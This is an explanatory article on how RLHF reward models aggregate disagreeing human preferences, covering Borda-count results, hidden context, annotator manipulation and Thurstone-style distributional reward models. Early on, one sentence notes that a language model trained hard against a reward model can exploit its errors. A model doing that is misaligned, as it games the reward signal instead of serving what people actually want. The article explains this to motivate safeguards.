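# Distributional reward models and the detection of hidden context in preference data

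## What is a reward model, and what context is hidden from it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a possible response and returns a number meant to measure how good people would find that response. Developers train it on human judgements, usually choices between two responses to the same prompt, and then use its scores to train another AI system or to select among that system's outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, so human preferences serve as what Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls a "proxy signal".

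Most reward models give each response a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposes a distributional reward model, which gives each response a range of possible scores and their probabilities. A wide range can indicate that people judge the response differently for reasons that aren't in the model's data.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

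RLHF starts from a language model that already writes fluent text because developers trained it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the next steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. Then they have it produce several responses to the same prompt, ask annotators which of two they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

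Developers collect comparisons instead of more good answers because picking the better of two drafts is much easier than writing one. Writing good answers is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to write.

The last stage needs a brake. A reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and a language model that trains hard against it can end up exploiting the errors in the estimate. Developers therefore maximise the expected reward minus a penalty:

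E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the language model in training, and π_ref is the fine-tuned model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the language model moves from π_ref but does not correct the reward model's scores, so any preference that the reward model represents incorrectly still affects training.

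OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) was an early application to language models, and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of March 2022, made the three-stage recipe standard. Recipes have since grown. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes many rounds of training in which a reward model or a second language model scores the responses, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Human comparisons are still used for frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

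### One number per response

Developers usually build a reward model out of a pretrained language model. They remove the final layer, which predicts words, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. Call that number r(a) for a response a. (Much of the theory speaks of "alternatives" instead of responses, since the same mathematics covers any things that people compare.)

Getting from choices to numbers requires an assumption about how the numbers produce the choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

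P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Suppose a scores 1 and b scores 0. Then σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a wins about 73% of comparisons. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance that a wins, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

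To fit the scores, developers minimise the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If a scores 1 and b scores 0, each vote for a adds 0.31 to the total loss and each vote for b adds 1.31. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose a, the total loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is almost exactly 1.

So the Bradley-Terry model can perfectly fit a vote in which 27 of 100 annotators pick b. The model is usually read as assuming that all 100 share the same underlying scores, and that any one of them would pick b about 27% of the time. But the votes and the fitted scores would be the same if 27 annotators always preferred b.

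### Context that the reward model never sees

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Formally, they replace the utility u(a) of an alternative with u(a, z), where z stands for everything unseen and varies from one judgement to the next according to some probability distribution. An annotator in context z chooses a over b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), and a tie counts as half a win for each. The dataset records the choice without recording z. Even with unlimited data, then, a developer could learn only the average

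p(a, b) = E_z[O(a, b, z)]

where O is 1 if a has the higher utility in context z, 0 if b has, and ½ if they tie.

The paper's motivating example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The hidden context z is the user's income, and 80% of users come from high-income families. Suppose for simplicity that every low-income user wants the information and every high-income user prefers a different response. The Pell Grant response then wins 20% of its comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that pair scores it about 1.4 below the alternative. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

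The comparisons don't record who wanted the information or how much they wanted it. Each one records only which utility was larger, so a student whose college place depends on the grant counts as much as one who finds the paragraph slightly dull. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, as a result, the learned ranking follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which can differ from a ranking by average utility.

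The variable z can stand for very different things, and the paper groups them under four headings.

Developers pool judgements from many people and drop their names, so the annotator's identity becomes hidden context. Annotators may disagree because they interpret a question differently, not only because their tastes differ. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year Malaysia became independent, which is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for Malaysia as formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses to 107 locally contentious prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses and three participants. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and independent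 random acceptances at that rate would give about 80%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since they gave coherent local or practical arguments for many of the responses that a single-winner rule would discard.

**Mixed labelling objectives.** HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, contains one set of comparisons judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. When a developer merges the two sets, the instruction each annotator followed becomes hidden context. Annotators can prefer a detailed answer to a dangerous request when judging helpfulness but reject it when judging harmlessness. A single instruction can also create hidden context if annotators interpret it differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another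 and actionable to a third.

The same annotator might prefer one response on a Monday and another on a Friday, or change with the seasons, and a reward model that receives only the text can't take the date into account. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists more ordinary hidden factors: the annotator's fatigue and expertise, the design of the labelling interface, and "annotator drift", in which labels change over the course of a project.

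**Irrational or noisy choice.** Here z is a new error the annotator makes in each judgment. If u(a, z) = μ(a) + z(a), where μ(a) is a stable utility and z(a) is drawn independently from a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a classic account of noisy decisions. Real annotators can be very noisy. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Across 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, 29% of the paired ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 15 points.

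These errors also do not cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. A model that treats inconsistency as symmetric noise around a shared score would not capture this difference.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Measuring disagreement requires a dataset in which several people judged the same pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two such datasets in *Diverging Preferences* and released the individual judgements. Earlier releases had included only aggregates.

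MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, either choosing the response they preferred or declaring a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each, who rated every response separately for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned those ratings into preferences, counting a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant. They also restored the samples with high disagreement, which the standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

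A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. A stricter definition, which requires that each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator, gives 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 probably has the higher rate here because MultiPref annotators chose the label "significant" themselves, while in HelpSteer2 it is calculated by subtracting one response's score from the other's. Under either definition, there is far too much disagreement to attribute to a few careless annotators.

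The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes, which they sorted into ten categories within four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. The percentages below are the shares of diverging pairs that show each cause, and a pair can have more than one.

| Class | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
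| Task | Underspecification: which reading of the prompt is right | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format: lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the task is beyond the system's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
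| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One manner of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, made-up facts and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and people could reasonably prefer either. Underspecified prompts fit the formal definition of hidden context especially well. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust, scalable server and the other started behaving like one. The hidden context z in this case is the annotator's guess about what the user wanted.

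Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. This seems right as a description of what there was to disagree about. The exact percentages are uncertain because the samples were small and the three labellers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

It is less clear that the preferences are stable. A difference in length gives people something to disagree about, but the repeated ratings in PRISM suggest that some annotators who chose the long answer would not choose it again next week. We cannot tell from the votes alone. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) observe in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50–50 split could equally come from annotators who all choose at random, from two equal camps with firm and opposite views, or from people who have no preference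 and pick one because the form makes them.

A distributional reward model trained on such votes has the same ambiguity, so *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats a wide spread in the model's predicted rewards mainly as a reason to examine the data more closely. The spread is meant to describe variation in people's judgements, which would remain however much data one collected. This is distinct from epistemic uncertainty, which reflects what the model has not learned and would shrink with more data.

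## What does a Bradley-Terry model do when annotators disagree?

A Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score even when annotators disagree about it, so fitting the model has to combine their judgements somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it combines them by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. For a reward model, the Borda count of an alternative a is its average win rate:

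BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b p(a, b)

Here n is the number of alternatives, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which a beats b. The sum includes the comparison of a with itself, which counts as a tie and adds ½. According to the theorem, the fitted score r(a) is higher than r(b) exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b).

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof starts from the loss on a single pair. Write d for the score difference r(a) − r(c). The average loss on comparisons between a and c is

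−p(a, c) · log σ(d) − (1 − p(a, c)) · log σ(−d)

and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p(a, c), which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. Changing r(a) affects every pair that contains a. At the minimum of the total loss, the slopes for those pairs must therefore cancel:

Σ_c [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0, for every a

The fitted Bradley-Terry model can be wrong about individual pairs, but its errors for any one alternative add up to zero. So the Borda count of an alternative a is BC(a) = f(r(a)), where r(a) is its fitted score and f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(c)) over all alternatives c. Because f is the same for every alternative and increases with t, alternatives with higher Borda counts get higher scores.

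Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Zermelo assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula had generated the tournament results. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to annotators with conflicting preferences.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each alternative that can vary independently of the others. The last assumption is false for real reward models, because one set of network parameters produces all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and co-authors showing that a model whose score is a linear function of fixed features can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other, which a true Borda count could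 never do. The theorem is probably a good approximation for a flexible network. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on synthetic comparisons, and its scores closely matched the Borda counts.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO), but this doesn't avoid the problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

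### How the ranking can differ from average utility

The natural benchmark is expected utility, the average of u(a, z) over the hidden context z. If annotators could report their utilities as numbers, fitting those numbers by ordinary least squares would give the expected utility of each response. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their comparisons can rank the responses in a different order.

The college-admissions chatbot from the previous section shows how. Siththaranjan and colleagues attach no utilities to the example, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that seeing the Pell Grant information costs each of the 80% of users from high-income families 1 unit of utility, and gives each of the other 20% a gain of 10. The expected utility of showing it is

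0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

but the win rate is still 20%, and it would be the same whether the gain was 0.1 or 1,000. Any gain above 4 would make the expected utility positive.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify the error. With the penalty described earlier, the best language model produces each response with probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). At β = 1, the score gap of about 1.4 cuts the odds of the grant response against the alternative to a quarter of the reference model's odds. At β = 0.1, they fall to about a millionth of the reference model's odds.

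Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case with three alternatives to show that the problem goes beyond majority rule, which gives the same ranking as Borda count when there are only two alternatives. The table lists the utilities for each group of annotators.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
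| Expected utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Alternative a beats b in 60% of comparisons and beats c in 60%, while b beats c in 90%. Every majority agrees with the order of the expected utilities, which is a, b, c. Yet b has the highest Borda count, because its large win over c outweighs its loss to a.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these win rates gives scores of about 1.17 for b, 1.03 for a and 0 for c. The model predicts that b beats a 54% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. It also overestimates how often a beats c (74% predicted, 60% true) and underestimates how often b beats c (76% predicted, 90% true). No set of three scores could reproduce all three win rates, and the scores with the lowest loss rank b first.

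Some developers replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that the scores then follow a different voting rule, Copeland, which ranks alternatives by how many rivals each beats by majority. In the three-alternative case, this would rank alternative a first. In the Pell Grant example, using only the majority's choice would make things worse, because it would remove the votes of the 20% who wanted the information from the training data.

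### Why strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues also derived a formula that explains the difference between the two rankings:

BC(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))]

F_z(u) is the share of alternatives that give an annotator in context z less utility than u, with ties counted as half, so F_z converts the annotator's utility for a into a percentile among all the alternatives. The Borda count averages these percentiles, whereas expected utility averages the utilities themselves.

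In the three-alternative case, 60% of annotators rank a first, at a percentile of 0.83, and the other 40% rank it last, at 0.17, for an average of 0.57. Alternative b averages 0.60, because 70% of annotators rank it second, at 0.50, and 30% rank it first, at 0.83. If the 60% valued a at 1,000 instead of 10, its expected utility would rise to 600, but its Borda count would not change.

The same thing happens less severely with many alternatives. If an annotator's utilities follow a normal distribution, moving a response from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile from 50 to 84. Moving it from two standard deviations above the mean to three raises its percentile only from 97.7 to 99.9, although the gain in utility is the same. Judged by expected utility, the Borda count therefore gives too little weight to very good and very bad outcomes.

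### When the two rankings agree

There is a condition under which none of this matters. Call the difference between an annotator's utility for a response and the response's expected utility its noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches expected utility if the noise is independent across alternatives and has the same distribution for each of them. (They add a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform noise both satisfy.)

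Suppose a has a higher expected utility than b. The two have the same noise when compared with any third alternative c, so a must beat c at least as often as b does. In a direct comparison, a beats b more than half the time. Therefore, a has a higher Borda count.

This condition fits the standard case, in which annotators share the same tastes and make random slips. It doesn't fit the Pell Grant example, where users disagree far more about the response that discusses the grant than about the alternative. Independence is also doubtful whenever annotators have stable tastes, because someone who likes one long answer more than average will tend to like other long answers too. If all responses did have the same noise distribution, their spreads would be equal, and a distributional reward model would have no unusually divisive responses to flag. Such a model might therefore be useful mostly when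 the condition fails.

### Why no other method can guarantee the right order

Perhaps a better loss function could extract expected utility from the same votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues ruled this out with a small example. Let a have utility 0 for everyone, and let half of the annotators prefer b while the other half prefer a. The following two populations both fit that description:

| | Half who prefer b | Half who prefer a | Expected utility of b |
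|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Population 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In both populations, b wins exactly 50% of comparisons. A learning method that receives only comparisons gets the same data from each and must return the same ranking. But b is better than a in population 1 and worse in population 2, so the ranking is wrong for one of them. More comparisons would not fix this, and neither would replacing the single score with a distribution.

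In this proof annotators always choose the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues proved that the impossibility remains with realistic, noisy annotators, even though people with strong preferences choose more consistently than people who hardly care, as long as the developer doesn't know who cast which vote. In one of the proofs in the appendix to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, everyone's utilities in an arbitrary population are multiplied by 100, and enough completely indifferent people are added that the original group makes up 1% of the total. The expected utilities stay the same, but 99% of the votes are now coin flips, so every win rate lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. With larger multipliers and proportionally more indifferent people, the data come as close to pure coin flips as one likes, whatever the correct ranking is.

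The loss of utility is limited if annotators are noisy enough. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated the limit in *Distortion of AI Alignment* for utilities between 0 and 1 and annotators who pick a over b with probability σ(s · (u(a) − u(b))). Suppose s = 5, so that an annotator with the strongest possible preference follows it 99.3% of the time. Their formula then guarantees that the Borda winner has at least 16% of the highest available expected utility. If each annotator gives one comparison and there are many alternatives, no method can guarantee more than about 39%. A voting rule called maximal lotteries reaches that figure by picking a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Both guarantees shrink towards zero as annotators become more consistent.

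These are worst cases over all possible populations, and the typical loss may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and used them to relabel HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta. A standard reward model, trained on the vote of one randomly chosen type per pair, ordered 89.6% of test pairs correctly by average reward. A second model, trained on labels obtained by asking all three types repeatedly until they agreed, reached 93.9%. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that they all choose one response rather than the other depend only on the sum of their reward differences, so unanimous votes reveal the average. The gain of 4.3 percentage points was modest, and it required a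 label from every type for every pair, which few developers could get from real people.

### The result depends on which responses developers sample

The Borda count of a response depends on which responses it is compared with. In the three-alternative case, b ranks first only because of its 90% win rate against c. If c made up less than a quarter of the responses that annotators saw, a would have the higher average win rate and rank first, even with the same annotators and the same preferences.

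Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a much smaller change is enough. Two types of annotator are equally common, and both choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 beats response 1 in only 50.2% of comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 57% of the time, while response 2 beats response 3 52% of the time. Response 2 therefore has the higher Borda count if response 3 makes up 2% of the sample, but response 1 has the higher count if that share is 4%. Unlimited data would not remove this effect, because it comes from the mixture of responses in the sample.

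To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups favoured each answer and calculated the Borda rankings. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking, and for 136 of those it could change the top answer. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. The 20% figure is only a rough guide to preference data, because survey answers aren't chatbot responses and the estimates treat each political group as uniform. It does suggest that the effect also occurs outside invented examples.

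Developers of language models often change the mixture, usually without meaning to, because they use a language model to generate the responses being compared, and it tends to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies of a response can change the scores of unrelated responses. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the scores then depend on how developers choose to measure closeness.

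The responses sampled for comparison may also differ from those the language model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which a response c appears in nearly all comparisons, although the language model almost never writes c and the penalty in RLHF keeps it rare. RLHF then mainly has to choose between a and b, but their scores mostly reflect how each did against c. Here the loss of expected utility can grow exponentially with s, far beyond the limit for the Borda winner alone.

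The theorem also applies to public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to their votes, so its ranking follows the Borda count. Gölz and colleagues warn that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, which can affect the ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines how much strategic choices about which models to enter can raise a model's rank under the Borda count. It also tests a variant that gives 1/r points for r-th place, so most of the points go to the top few places.

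### Annotators can gain by misreporting

Voting theorists have long known that a Borda count can reward dishonest votes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have the same incentive. In the three-alternative case, the 60% of annotators who value a at 10 see it lose to b, which they value at 3. Suppose some of them vote honestly except when comparing b with c, where they choose c although they prefer b. This lowers b's win rate, and once slightly more than 10% of all annotators do it, a has the highest Borda count.

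Here the false votes happen to produce the same order as expected utility, but the same tactic can also help a group whose favourite has a low expected utility. To use it, annotators must know roughly how others vote and recognise the rival response when it appears. An organised group that gives feedback on a public chatbot might have the knowledge and motive to do this, while a crowd worker who judges unrelated pairs for a fixed fee probably has neither.

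Other ways of combining preferences can also be manipulated. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a separate reward function for each annotator and then combine them. It proves that two existing methods give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. One of these methods maximises the sum of the annotators' rewards, and a single dishonest annotator can make its result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

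They also proved that if no annotator can ever gain by lying, the method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. The theorem implies that a rule under which no voter can ever gain by lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the annotators' estimated reward parameters, which nearly removes the incentive to lie under further assumptions about the available policies. This requires knowing which annotator cast each vote.

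A Borda count limits a dishonest annotator's influence more than a sum of estimated rewards does. If k annotators vote equally often on every pair, each can change any win rate by at most 1/k, however strong a preference they claim to have.

### The case for Borda count

This limit is also the best argument for the rule when everyone is honest. Under expected utility, a small group with extreme preferences can decide the outcome for everyone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group "could be quite dangerous". Expected utility also requires a common scale for comparing feelings or interests across people, for example to say that a low-income student gains 10 and a high-income student loses 1. Percentiles avoid that comparison by giving each annotator the same range, from least to most preferred.

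Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. In the three-alternative case, no annotator ranks b last, while 40% rank a last. b is a reasonable choice for a chatbot that gives everyone the same kind of answer.

The usual complaint about the Borda count is that it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but the Borda count ranks medium first. A medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.01. With a difference this small, RLHF would hardly favour medium summaries unless the penalty β was very weak.

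The appendix to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a harder case. Ninety per cent of annotators slightly prefer response 2, valuing it at 1 and response 1 at 0.5. The other 10% find response 2 offensive and value it at −10. Expected utility favours response 1, while the Borda count favours response 2 by 0.53 to 0.47. Which ranking is better depends on why the 10% object. Most people would want the objection to prevail if response 2 contains a slur against the 10%, but probably not if it merely mentions a political party they hate. The votes don't show the reason, and a single score doesn't even show that the response is divisive.

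## How can a spread of scores be learned from comparisons?

Annotators only pick a winner in each comparison, so developers who want to know how divisive a response is have to infer the spread of its scores from the pattern of wins and losses. In 1927, long before language models, the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* described a model of paired comparisons in which every item has an average position on a scale and a spread around that average.

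### Thurstone's model

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. People who compare the same two specimens on several occasions sometimes change their answer. Thurstone therefore assumed that the perceived excellence of a specimen varies between occasions and follows a normal distribution. The standard deviation of this distribution is the specimen's "discriminal dispersion". It is large for a specimen that looks excellent one day and poor another.

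On each occasion, the judge prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The difference between the two perceived values is also normally distributed, so

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_aσ_b))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each specimen's perceived value, ρ is the correlation between the two perceived values in a judgement, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t.

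Suppose that a has a mean of 1, b has a mean of 0.5, and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the fraction is 0.5/0.71 and a wins 76% of comparisons. If a's standard deviation is 2 instead, the denominator rises to 2.06 and a wins only 60%. Its mean is still 0.5 higher than b's, but its perceived value varies so much that it often falls below b's.

The correlation term covers influences on both specimens at once. A judge in a generous mood might see more excellence than usual in both, which makes ρ positive. With ρ at 0.5 and both standard deviations at 0.5, a would win 84% of comparisons instead of 76%, because the effects of the mood partly cancel. Thurstone also described the opposite effect, in which an unusually fine specimen makes the other one look worse. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that choices between pairs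 cannot in general reveal these correlations, but choices of the best of three can.

Thurstone first set out the model for one judge who compares each pair many times, then extended it to a group whose members compare each pair once. For a group, the spread combines differences between people with each person's inconsistency. Thurstone thought it was safe to assume a normal distribution for a group unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the items being compared. The users in the Pell Grant example are split like this, so the distribution of their utilities has two peaks.

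### How win rates can reveal a spread

Thurstone argued, by counting equations, that one win rate per pair can determine both a mean and a standard deviation for each item if there are enough items. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair's win rate gives one equation. If the correlation between items' scores is zero, there are 2n unknowns. The scale has no natural origin or unit, so Thurstone set one item's mean and standard deviation by convention, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Three items give three equations for four unknowns, which isn't enough, but four items give six equations for six unknowns.

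A model can learn the spread of a response's scores from how often the response beats rivals of different strengths. A divisive response, whose scores have a wide spread, loses to weak rivals and beats strong ones more often than a response with the same mean and a narrower spread. For example, suppose a response has a mean of 0 and all its rivals have a standard deviation of 0.5. If its own standard deviation is also 0.5, it beats a rival with a mean of −1 in 92% of comparisons and a rival with a mean of 1 in 8%. If its standard deviation is 2, the figures are 69% and 31%.

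Ignoring differences in spread distorts the scale. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, Thurstone gave an example with three specimens, A, B and C, each with a spread 1.5 times as large as the one before. B beats A in 71% of comparisons, and C beats B equally often. A model that assumes equal spreads would put the same distance between A and B as between B and C, but the second distance is 1.5 times the first.

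### Fixing the spread gives a model close to Bradley-Terry

Estimating a separate spread for each specimen took a great deal of arithmetic in 1927, so Thurstone also offered simpler versions of the model. The simplest, called Case V, sets ρ to zero and every standard deviation to 1:

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √2)

Thurstone warned that the assumption of equal spreads "should not be made without experimental test". He later proposed such a test and a way to estimate the spreads in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*.

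Case V has almost the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes both as P(a beats b) = F(μ_a − μ_b), where F is the cumulative normal curve for Case V, the usual Thurstone model, and the logistic curve for Bradley-Terry. Cattelan fits the normal version to 303 Vienna students' choices between universities for a semester abroad. London scores 0.98 and Paris 0.56, so the model predicts that London beats Paris 66% of the time. That is also the actual rate if each "no preference" counts as half a vote for each university.

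Setting every standard deviation in Thurstone's model to 1.2 matches its scale to that of Bradley-Terry, and the two models' predicted win rates then differ by less than one percentage point for any difference in scores. It would therefore take a lot of data to tell the models apart, and the choice between them rarely matters in practice. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) treats both as members of a single family.

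A Bradley-Terry model can also be read as having a spread, but it is the same for every response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives the model's formula by adding random noise to each score, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) with a standard deviation of about 1.28. The model can't widen the spread for a divisive response, so it can represent disagreement only by moving the scores closer together. A 60% win rate on a pair always corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 between the scores, whatever the reason for the split.

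Fang and colleagues also observed this shrinkage in trained models. They fitted one Bradley-Terry model to soft labels, meaning the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, and another to the majority's choice. The model fitted to soft labels gave smaller gaps between scores.

### The mean-and-variance model

The first variant of distributional preference learning (DPL) is Thurstone's model with the correlation set to zero and a neural network supplying the means and standard deviations. Siththaranjan and colleagues started from Meta's Llama-2-7B and gave it a final layer with two outputs, f₁ and f₂, instead of the usual one. For each response,

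μ = f₁ and σ = log(1 + exp(f₂))

The second formula is the softplus function, which smoothly maps any number to a positive one. It is needed because the raw output f₂ can be any number, but a standard deviation must be positive. For example, an f₂ of −0.43 becomes a standard deviation of 0.5, and an f₂ of 1.85 becomes 2.

When an annotator chooses a over b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

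The loss is the negative log probability of the observed choice, as in Bradley-Terry training. The data don't include a correct value for the spread σ, so training adjusts σ only through its effect on the predicted win rates.

The earlier example shows how this works. With means of 1 and 0.5 and b's standard deviation at 0.5, the losses are as follows:

| | One vote for a | One vote for b | Average if a gets 76% | Average if a gets 60% |
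|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ_a = 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| σ_a = 2 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

A narrow distribution gives a lower loss than a wide one when annotators choose the favourite, a, but a much higher loss when they don't. The narrow distribution has the lower average loss if annotators choose a 76% of the time, but the wide one does if they choose it only 60% of the time, because the narrow distribution's large losses are then more frequent.

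For any pair of responses where μ_a is higher than μ_b, each vote for a lowers both standard deviations and each vote for b raises them. These effects cancel out when the predicted win rate equals the actual one, so inconsistent votes raise the standard deviations until the model is no longer overconfident. Each effect is proportional to the standard deviation's current size, so a vote for b tends to increase the larger one more.

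The model can also reduce the loss on a pair by moving the means closer together instead of widening the spread. If both standard deviations stay at 0.5, bringing the means to within 0.17 of each other also gives a 60% win rate. Both solutions fit the votes on this pair equally well, so only comparisons with other responses can distinguish them. In those comparisons, a wide spread predicts the flatter pattern of win rates described above. A pair with equal means gives no information about the spread, because the predicted win rate is 50% whatever the standard deviations are.

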